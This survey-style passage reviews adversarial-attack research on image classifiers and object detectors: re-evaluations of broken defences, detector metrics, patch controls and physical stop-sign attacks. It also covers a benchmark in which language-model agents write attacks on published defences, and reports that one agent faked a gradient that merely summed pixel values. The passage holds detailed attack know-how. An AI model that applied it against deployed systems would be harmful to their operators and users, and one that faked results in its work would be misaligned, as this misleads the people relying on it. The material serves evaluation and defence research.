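Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues then studied 13 more defences from leading conferences, including one for speech recognition, and defeated them all at least partly.

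The table gives some of the results. The L∞ budget is about 8 brightness levels, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 2.6.

| Defence | Re-evaluated | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
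| Error-correcting codes, CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup Inference, CIFAR-10 | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version), CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The 32.8% for random resizing covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it isn't strictly a robust accuracy. The 43.9% for Mixup Inference is only 1.4 percentage points higher than the 42.5% that the underlying model reached without the defence.

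Adversarial training held up on its own. Athalye and colleagues could not push the best-known version's accuracy under attack below what its developers had claimed, and measured 47% on CIFAR-10. Adding another defence sometimes lowered that accuracy, to 30% with thermometer encoding and 0.16% with k-Winners-Take-All. The added defences spoiled the gradients, which weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

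According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many developers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence. A lack of techniques was no longer the problem, since Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 attacks used only known ones.

### Why each attack took design work

The simplest case in the 2020 study was the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels. Its developers had tested it with only ten iterations of projected gradient descent. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time.

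| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack of a different kind | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

A program could have tried most of these settings automatically. Breaking the other defences required someone to understand why the attack was failing. For the defence based on error-correcting codes, the researchers read the source code and found a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that chain and changing the loss reduced accuracy to below 20%, and repeated attempts aimed at each wrong label reduced it to below 5%.

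k-Winners-Take-All sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so a tiny change to the image makes the output jump. More iterations of the usual attack did not help. The researchers plotted the loss around some images, saw that each gradient was valid only over a minute distance, and averaged 20,000 gradients from the surrounding area at each of 100 steps. That comes to two million gradients per image, compared with the roughly 10,000 passes that AutoAttack needs at most. Here expertise did not replace computation, but it told the researchers where a large amount of computation would pay off.

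A third defence, The Odds are Odd, tried to detect adversarial examples by checking how the model's scores changed when noise was added to the image. It caught ordinary attacks because the images they produced were either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues made each altered image produce the same scores as an unaltered picture from another class, which reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to zero.

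No single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They describe each investigation in detail, including failed ideas, but do not report how many hours it took.

This omission follows from how the field defines robustness. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends whatever time is needed. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is right if the question is whether a misleading change exists, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular attacker would bother to find one.

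Computing time sometimes limits the evaluator too. One version of ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, would have taken about ten years of processor time to train. Tramèr and colleagues did not test it because they could not get a trained copy. A defence that takes this long to train can therefore remain unbroken because no one has been able to test it.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

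The pattern continued with a more recent defence, published in 2024. It feeds the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a voting rule called CrossMax. The paper, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, before adding adversarial training.

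The defence also had unusual evidence in its favour. When its developers searched for changes to a blank image that would make the model classify it as a cat, the changed image had cat-like features. Earlier researchers had seen such recognizable changes with models that really were robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was strong enough to support the claim that the defence was robust. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak.

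They then trained the defence with its developers' public code and attacked 100 test images from each collection with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each row below adds something to the attack in the row above, starting from projected gradient descent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
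| Built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with one from a second research group lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. With 100 images, chance can shift a result of 62% by about 10 points and a result of 11% by about 6, which is far too little to explain the drop from 62% to 11%.

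The biggest single gain on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from noticing that CrossMax was spoiling the gradient and replacing CrossMax with a simple average while building the attack. The second group increased its attack from 100 steps to 1,000 and gained only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the version whose code is public. The developers also reported results for larger models and for models with adversarial training, but Zhang and colleagues could not test those because they had not been released.

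The attackers also made a mistake, a bug in the first version of their report that let the changes to the images grow to as much as ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found it. Zhang and colleagues corrected their figures and now save the altered images to disk, where a separate program evaluates them. Claims that a defence is broken therefore need independent checking as much as claims that it is robust.

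Zhang and colleagues used no new techniques. They describe breaking a defence as mainly applying known techniques rigorously until one works. That sounds easier to automate than the 2020 study suggested.

### Can an AI agent do the work?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences. The models worked as agents, meaning they could write and run code, read the results and try again.

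To collect the defences, the researchers searched more than 600,000 preprints and narrowed them down to 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different methods. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They got the defences from 46 papers running, which gave 51 implementations. At three hours per paper, trying to run the code from all 211 papers would take over 600 hours of skilled work, not including any attacks.

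The benchmark also has 24 teaching versions of defences from the literature. They come from a Google course on testing robustness and were rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

For each defence, the agent gets the source code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return versions of the images altered within the budget, which is the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images, so a model with 90% clean accuracy must fall below 45%.

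The highest possible score under this rule is unknown and may be well below 51. The 51 implementations include several adversarially trained models, and some of these may be robust enough that no attack within the budget could halve their accuracy.

Language models that wrote an attack from a defence's paper and code broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, the best model broke three. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that divides the work into four stages. It must turn the defended model into a simple function from image to scores (the forward pass), make that function differentiable so that it has a gradient, run the fast gradient sign method, and extend this to an iterative attack. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations got through each stage.

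| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real code, breaking 11 of 51 defences, or about 21%. Of its 40 failures, 20 were ordinary software problems at the forward pass, before the attack had begun. In nine others, it could not make the model differentiable, and in nine more, its gradient was not useful for the attack. In one of these last nine, the agent had made up a gradient that summed the pixel values. Most of the failures after the forward pass were the same gradient problems that had misled human evaluators.

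Old software was a particular obstacle. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would be 11 of 35, or 31%.

The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the teaching versions, breaking 18 of 24, while its successor broke 13. The paper gives the older model's result on real code as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another (11.8% and 17.6%), and its headline figure of 13% matches neither. The stage counts support 6. Either way, the same agent succeeded several times as often on the teaching versions as on real code. The differences between the two Claude models are less certain, since they amount to only five defences in each set.

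The benchmark also includes several of the defences described above. For three of them, the table roughly compares the agents with the experts on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean accuracy in the benchmark | After the best agent's attack | After the experts' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

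The agents and the experts attacked different versions of the defences, and Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some of them. The k-Winners-Take-All result may also depend partly on attack code that the experts had published years earlier. Carlini and colleagues doubt that prior exposure to published attacks helped the agent much, because adding the attack paper to its instructions did not noticeably raise its success rate. For the other two defences in the table, treating an agent's failure as evidence of robustness would have been badly misleading.

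### The price of an automated attack

Running the agent cost from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with o1, a model from OpenAI. If these fees were the same for real and teaching code, all 51 real implementations would cost $26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $191 with o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six defences, at about $4 each, and o1 broke three, at about $64 each. The runs also took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, apparently for the full set of 75 implementations.

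These figures leave out the human work of designing the agent and getting old code to run. The 2025 scores also come from language models that newer ones have long since replaced, so they don't show what an agent could do to these defences today. A search of research preprints found no rerun of the benchmark with 2026 models, though results may exist elsewhere. In related work on attacking language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed stronger attacks than the existing ones, and it recommends automated attack design as the minimum test for any defence.

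### If expertise stops being scarce

A defence can stay unbroken because it is strong or because no capable person has tried to break it. Carlini and colleagues note that the academic community rarely treats breaking one defence as a research contribution, so attack papers usually target eight or more at once. Researchers have shown that more than 30 peer-reviewed defences are ineffective, but hundreds of papers propose defences, and determined outsiders have probably never tested many of these.

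Cheap automated attacks would make it harder to excuse this lack of testing. Even at the highest price in the 2025 benchmark, one attempt on each of the 211 defence papers would cost less than $800 in fees, if the code ran. Developers could run such an attack before publishing, and reviewers could ask for the result. A successful attack would show that the defence fails, once someone had checked that the changes stayed within the perturbation budget. A failed attack would be only weak evidence that the defence works until agents could reliably break defences that experts have already broken.

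Cheap attacks would also weaken any claim that a system is safe because few people know how to attack it. Suppose that designing an attack takes a specialist 80 hours at $100 an hour. A fraud worth $1,000 would not repay that $8,000, but it would easily repay an agent's fee of $64. The 80 hours are invented, because the re-evaluations described here include no measured figure. The real labour cost may also be falling, so defenders have little basis for relying on it to deter attackers.

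Carlini and colleagues partly agree that breaking research code is different from breaking a product. Research code is often messy and poorly documented, which makes an agent's task harder, but it is also short, whereas a product may have hundreds of thousands of lines. They conclude that research code is neither strictly harder nor strictly easier to attack. Given the gap between teaching versions and real implementations, we should not assume that success on one kind of code will carry over to another.

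The benchmark also gives the agent information that a product's owner would normally withhold, most importantly the source code and the trained model. An attacker without the model would still have to steal or imitate it, however easy it becomes to design the attack. The reply is therefore a fair objection to treating 11 of 51 as the share of commercial systems that an agent could defeat. It does not support a paper's claim of 62% robust accuracy against a white-box attacker, because that claim is about the research code, and an attack on that code is enough to refute it.

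## How is damage measured on object detectors?

The results so far come almost entirely from classifiers, which can make only one kind of error, a wrong label. Attacks on detectors can also hide objects or make false ones appear. Most evaluations reduce these failures to one score, mean average precision (mAP), so quite different failures can produce the same score.

### One score for three failures

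Precision is the share of the detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision (AP) combines the two for one class. The evaluator sorts the detections by confidence, goes down the list, and records the precision so far each time a detection matches a real object. AP is the sum of these precisions divided by the number of real objects, so a missed object counts as zero. Benchmarks use slightly different versions of this calculation.

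Suppose a picture shows four people, A to D. The table lists a detector's output without an attack and under three attacks, with the most confident detection first.

| Rank | No attack | Hiding | Appearing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | False person | A |
| 2 | B | B | A | B |
| 3 | C | – | False person | C, labelled "dog" |
| 4 | D | – | B | D, labelled "dog" |
| 5 | – | – | False person | – |
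| 6 | – | – | C | – |
| 7 | – | – | False person | – |
| 8 | – | – | D | – |
| Precision, all reports | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| AP for "person" | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the hiding attack, the precisions are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 50%. Under the appearing attack, they are 1/2, 2/4, 3/6 and 4/8, which also average 50%. A camera that misses half the intruders therefore gets the same AP as one that finds them all but raises one false alarm per intruder. Mislabelling gives the same AP for "person" as hiding, because only A and B are still detected as people. The two people mislabelled as dogs can also lower the AP for "dog".

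AP can also miss damage because it depends only on the order of the detections. If the four false detections ranked below the four real ones, AP would stay at 100% even though half the detections were wrong. If an attack lowered every confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 without changing the order, AP would also stay at 100%, but a product that ignores detections below 0.5 would report nobody.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) points out that even if a patch hid a Jeep from the detector, it would create several false detections centred on the Jeep. An evaluator who counted only missed vehicles would call this a success, although the detector would still report something at that spot. When the researchers fixed a real patch to the Jeep's roof, it did not appear to hide the Jeep or create false detections.

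### Effects and costs in 2020

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, made an early attempt to measure the effects and costs of detector attacks together. They report mAP, but they also define a success rate for each failure:

- **Hiding:** the share of originally detected objects for which no box remains in the same place.
- **Appearing:** the share of images in which the detector reports more objects than before.
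- **Mislabelling:** the share of originally detected objects that keep their box but get the label the attacker chose.

The rate for appearing attacks is the crudest. One false object in an image counts the same as a hundred, and an attack that removes two real objects and adds two false ones doesn't count.

The study tests six detectors, five on PASCAL VOC and one on MS COCO, which are standard collections of photographs with labelled objects. YOLOv3 and SSD predict boxes and labels in one stage, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. The table shows results for the study's own white-box attack, TOG, which ran for ten iterations with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The times include running the detector.

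| Detector | mAP before | mAP after | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet version (VOC) | 83.4% | 0.6% | 0.98 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet version (VOC) | 71.8% | 0.4% | 0.59 |
| SSD300 (VOC) | 76.1% | 0.9% | 0.39 |
| SSD512 (VOC) | 79.8% | 0.7% | 0.69 |
| Faster R-CNN (VOC) | 67.4% | 2.6% | 1.68 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet version (COCO) | 54.2% | 3.5% | 1.02 |

An attacker with full knowledge could therefore make any of these undefended detectors almost useless in under two seconds per image. TOG attacks aimed at one failure at a time reduced YOLOv3's mAP on VOC to 0.3% for hiding, 0.3% for appearing and about 3% for mislabelling. The failures differed in the number of detected objects, which fell sharply under hiding, rose sharply under appearing and hardly changed under mislabelling.

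Three other attacks work only on Faster R-CNN, and comparing them with TOG shows the trade-offs between different kinds of effort. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look, and identical images score 1.

| Attack on Faster R-CNN | mAP after | Seconds per image | Largest change, in levels | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.6% | 1.68 | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.6% | 7.99 | 6 | 0.999 |
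| RAP | 4.8% | 4.04 | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.1% | 0.17 | 87 | 0.652 |

UEA is fast because a separate network, trained in advance, produces the altered image. The detector takes 0.14 of the 0.17 seconds. DAG's changes are the hardest to see, but the attack takes almost five times as long as TOG.

DAG's faint changes are also fragile. When Faster R-CNN processed the altered images at 300 × 300 pixels instead of 600 × 600, its mAP under DAG was 62.9%, close to the 65.3% for unaltered images of that size. TOG still reduced it to 50.2%. UEA, which produces 300 × 300 images, did the most damage at that size, reducing mAP to 3.9%. An mAP measured at one resolution can therefore be misleading if the product uses another.

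Chow and colleagues also tested whether images altered for one detector fool another. Images altered for SSD512 cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.4% to 36.0%, but images altered for Faster R-CNN only cut SSD512's from 79.8% to 78.1%. Both detectors use the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, so a shared backbone doesn't guarantee transfer. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found more transfer between detectors with the same type of backbone. But in Chow and colleagues' 2020 results, attacks built on SSD also worked fairly well on YOLOv3, which has a different backbone, so the choice of surrogate, the detector used to build the attack, seems to have mattered more than a shared backbone.

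A transferred attack may also cause a different failure from the one intended. In one example image, a mislabelling attack built on SSD300 made SSD512 report extra objects instead.

### Did newer detectors hold up better?

In their 2024 evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues ran five attacks with public code on 5,000 COCO images. TOG is a white-box attack, DPatch and DPAttack add patches, and CAT and EBAD use surrogates, which in this test included both target detectors. The researchers allowed each attack ten iterations, which they call "queries", and gave all but the patch attacks an L∞ budget of 10/255.

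| Attack | mAP left, Faster R-CNN (58.1% before) | mAP left, YOLOv3 (52.8% before) |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, any error | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| TOG, hiding | 40.2% | 32.1% |
| TOG, appearing | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| EBAD | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| DPAttack | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| CAT | 48.4% | 44.3% |
| DPatch | 54.4% | 50.7% |

The paper also gives percentage drops, but some don't match its own formula. For example, TOG's appearing attack lowers the score from 58.1% to 45.0%, which is a drop of 22.5%, but the paper reports 14.77%.

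TOG did much less damage here than in 2020, when ten iterations with a smaller budget cut YOLOv3's mAP on COCO to 3.5%. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for another software library and used different trained copies of the detectors, and they warn that their results may differ from the original ones. As with robust accuracy, the mAP under one attack is only an upper bound, so 21.7% is weak evidence of how robust YOLOv3 is. DPatch's poor result is partly due to the limit of ten iterations, since its developers had used up to 200,000.

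To compare newer and older detectors, the researchers used four surrogates (YOLOv3, SSD, Faster R-CNN and FCOS) to create altered images, then tested those images on other detectors. They also tested random noise with the same L∞ budget. The paper gives the number of detectors as 26, but its results list 23. The table shows six of those 23, with each detector's drop in mAP as a percentage of its original mAP.

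| Detector | Drop from random noise | Drop from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2% | 27.6% |
| DETR | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet version | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| GLIP, largest version | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO, larger version | 2.5% | 6.1% |

RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO are the newest designs in the table, and GLIP and Grounding DINO were also trained on text. All three held up better than most older detectors, but one version of YOLOv3 did about as well as RTMDet. Noise alone caused about a fifth of Libra R-CNN's drop and two fifths of Grounding DINO's, so the attack pattern itself harmed the newest models even less than the totals suggest.

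All four surrogates were older designs, which favoured the newer detectors. Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP in a pair of surrogates increased the drop for the smaller Grounding DINO from 5.8% to 8.0%. The direction of transfer also matters for patches. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches trained on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches trained on YOLO models fooled D-DETR 16% to 62% of the time.

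Attacks built directly on the target are a harder test, and the evidence that DETR withstands them is weak. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, on 500 pictures, EBAD lowered DETR's mAP by only 8.0% when it used DETR itself as the surrogate, compared with 8.8% when it used RetinaNet, an older detector. Since EBAD gained nothing from access to DETR, it is probably a poor attack on DETR. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) confirms that attacks transfer poorly from older detectors to the DETR family, and finds that direct attacks do more damage.

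Accuracy also fell much more on small objects than on large ones, which the overall scores don't show. Under the attack with four surrogates, the larger Grounding DINO lost 14.2% of its mAP on objects under 32 × 32 pixels and 3.5% on those over 96 × 96. Nguyen and colleagues did not report the effect of noise by object size, so part of that gap may not be due to the attack pattern.

### Patches with a limited number of queries

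An attacker who sees only a detector's outputs has to use queries to find both a pattern for the patch and a place to put it. PatchBandit, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026), searches for both at once. It makes a separate patch for each image, starting with a small one and enlarging it only when the detector's confidence stops falling.

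The attack targets the class that the detector reports with the highest confidence, s₀. If c is the highest confidence for that class after the attack, the attack succeeds only if

s₀ − c ≥ 0.25 and c ≤ 0.10

A bicycle detected at 0.95 must therefore fall to 0.10 or lower, and one at 0.30 to 0.05. If the picture shows several bicycles, all must fall below the limit. This is a strict test for the chosen class, but it ignores everything else in the picture and doesn't distinguish hiding an object from mislabelling it. In one of the paper's examples, the detector's top answer changed from a boat at 0.91 to a cat at 0.92.

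| | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growing patch:** success | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |
| Median share of the picture covered | 8.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Median queries, main results | 1,079 | 177 | 290 |
| Median queries, patch-size comparison | 49 | 8 | 290 |
| **Fixed 160-pixel patch:** success | 71.1% | 79.6% | 55.4% |
| Share of the picture covered | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
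| Median queries, main results | 133 | 111 | 35 |
| Median queries, patch-size comparison | 6 | 5 | 35 |

The paper gives two different query counts for the same attacks on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The larger count is about 22 times the smaller in all four cases, so the smaller may be the number of rounds, each with about 22 queries. For YOLOS the two counts are identical, and their unit is unclear. The paper also describes a cap on queries without giving its value, and it does not give the dataset or the number of test images.

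The paper's confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN also can't be right as labelled, because 89.7% of the attacks succeeded and each success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

A query count for a patch attack is hard to interpret without the patch size, because an attack can save queries by using a larger patch. A version of the attack that enlarges the patch sooner cut the queries on YOLOv5 from 1,079 to 529, with almost the same success rate and patch size. On YOLOS it cut them from 290 to 47.5, but the median patch grew from 8.3% to 14.8% of the image.

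MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) compare their attack with an earlier one, for which they list 23.2% AP within 110,000 queries. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023), which introduced the earlier attack, reports the same two numbers for Tiny-YOLOv3, a small detector. But MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe the result as a fall of 43 points, while *Patch of Invisibility* reports a fall from 100.0% to 23.2%, which is 76.8 points.

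The two attacks also differ in scope. Lapid and colleagues made one patch to hide people in any picture, so the attacker searches only once, whereas PatchBandit has to search again for every image. The 2026 paper claims to reduce the number of queries by more than three orders of magnitude, based on the median of 49. At 1,079 queries per image, the reduction is a factor of about 100 for one image and disappears after about 100 images.

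Even that comparison is rough. The 110,000 comes from testing 110 candidate patches in each of 1,000 rounds, but the method averages each candidate's result over training pictures, so the detector may have processed many more pictures than that. The patch sizes aren't comparable either, because Lapid and colleagues' patch covers 25% of the person's box, while PatchBandit's percentage is of the whole picture.

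### Separating the pattern from the covering

Any patch hides part of the object, so some detections would disappear even if the patch were blank. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 people without a patch, 75 when a blank patch covers part of each person, and 40 when an adversarial patch of the same size covers the same part. The adversarial patch removes 50 detections in total. Covering part of each person accounts for 15 of these, and the pattern accounts for the other 35, or 70% of the loss.

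A blank control patch must match the adversarial one in size and position. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found a correlation of 0.83 between patch size and the loss of vehicle detections in aerial images. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) used random noise patches as its control, and the larger noise patch alone reduced AP to 52.3%.

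In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) also used a noise patch when they tried to hide people from YOLOv2. They trained three patches to lower different outputs of the detector and applied all the patches to the test pictures in the same way. Recall without a patch was 100% because the detector's own detections served as the correct answers. The last two columns split the loss as in the example above.

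| Patch | Recall | Points lost to covering | Points lost to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% | 12.9 | – |
| Trained to lower the class score | 77.6% | 12.9 | 9.6 |
| Trained to lower class and objectness scores | 39.3% | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| Trained to lower the objectness score | 26.5% | 12.9 | 60.7 |

The pattern caused more than four fifths of the loss for the best patch, but less than half for the weakest trained patch. Measuring these shares required the control.

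Noise and blank patches don't show whether any busy, colourful pattern would work as well as an adversarial patch, so *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) also tested an adversarial patch turned upside down, which keeps its colours and shapes. The inverted patch performed poorly, so the detector was reacting to that particular pattern. The study also used a plain white patch, as did *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019), while *MVPatch* (2023) used grey and random-noise patches.

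Nguyen and colleagues' random noise is the equivalent control for changes to the whole image, but they report no results for blank versions of their two patch attacks. Chow and colleagues compare their attacks only with unaltered images. *Vision Transformers* (2025) leaves the comparison with ordinary and random-noise patches to future research. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 36.9% to 33.6% with a patch and to 20.9% with a patch and noise. It gives no result for noise alone, so a reader can't tell whether the patch contributed much to the fall to 20.9%.

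Lapid and colleagues also report no results for a blank patch, but their weaker attacks give a rough idea of its effect. Two simple search methods, using patches of the same size, left Tiny-YOLOv3 with about 80% AP. If a blank patch does no more damage than these patches, covering part of the image accounts for at most about 20 of the 76.8 points lost, and the pattern accounts for most of the rest.

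PatchBandit's results are harder to interpret, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no test with a blank patch and the attack favours positions near objects. A patch that covers 8.3% of the picture could hide most of an object that fills 10% of it. The fixed patch is larger, and it succeeded on 71.1% of the YOLOv5 images after very little optimisation, which suggests that its success came partly from covering objects. Unless the objects were very small, covering is a less likely explanation for the Faster R-CNN results, where the median patch took up only 0.9% of the picture.

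## Do printed attacks still work in front of a camera?

Researchers pasted most of the patches in the detector results into photographs as pixels, without printing them. Tests with road signs and cardboard have shown that printed patterns can also fool a model through a camera. How often they do is much less certain, because the physical tests are small, and several recent papers give exact figures for their digital tests but only charts or example pictures for the physical ones.

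### From the file to the camera

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe two sources of loss in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*. Some of it comes from the equipment, since printers can't match every colour and cameras add noise. The rest comes from the scene, through light, shadow, rotation, bending and objects that partly cover the pattern.

A camera captures less fine detail from farther away. Suppose a printed pattern is a chessboard of tiny black and white squares, and the camera is close enough to record one pixel per square. At twice the distance, each pixel covers two black squares and two white ones and comes out grey, so the pattern disappears from the image.

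A printed pattern looks narrower from the side, and at 60° it appears half as wide. Lighting changes its brightness and contrast. If shade makes black appear at 10% brightness and white at 50%, every brightness difference within the pattern shrinks by 60%. Motion blurs the pattern and changes the camera's distance and angle from one frame to the next. These effects can easily hide a change of 8 brightness levels, the usual limit for digital attacks, so physical attacks mostly use strong, visible patterns.

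The main remedy is to design the pattern for many views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates a range of viewing conditions t and looks for the pattern p with the best average result:

best pattern = the p with the lowest average of loss(t(p)) over the simulated conditions

The loss is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. Suppose a finely detailed pattern succeeds in 95% of simulated views at one distance but in only 10% and 5% at two others, an average of 37%. A coarser pattern succeeds in 70%, 65% and 60% at the same distances, an average of 65%. A search that averages over all three distances would choose the coarser pattern, even though a search based on the first distance alone would choose the fine one. Attackers often add penalties to the loss for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring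 pixels.

Averaging prepares a pattern only for the conditions the attacker simulated. It also takes more computation, because each step of the search tests several views instead of one.

### The dispute over stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that physical attacks posed little threat to self-driving cars. They reasoned that a car sees a sign from many distances, so it will read most frames correctly and make the right decision.

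The researchers photographed stop signs from a car, altered 100 of the pictures with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. The sheets are much smaller than real signs, so the short distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The table shows how often the YOLO detector found the sign.

| Printed picture | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
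| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative version of the same method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS search | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of them had a clear effect, but the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered prints, so the attacks had few detections left to remove.

Distance didn't always weaken the attack either. In a smaller test on a sign classifier, with 30 pictures, the fast gradient sign method did more damage at 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. Accuracy fell from 30% on unaltered prints to 7% on altered ones at 1.5 metres, and from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that an altered picture works best at some particular distance. None of their attacks averaged over distances, so the results show only that patterns designed for one view are unreliable in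 others, which doesn't support the paper's title. Lu and colleagues themselves ask whether someone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built such patterns for classifiers. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, and attacked two classifiers of their own. Figures differ between versions of the paper, and those here come from the April 2018 version. LISA-CNN recognizes 17 kinds of American sign and has 91% clean accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and has 95.7% clean accuracy.

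For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car approaching the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign.

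| Attack | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% of frames |
| Poster with an altered right-turn arrow | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | – |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% of frames |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% of frames |

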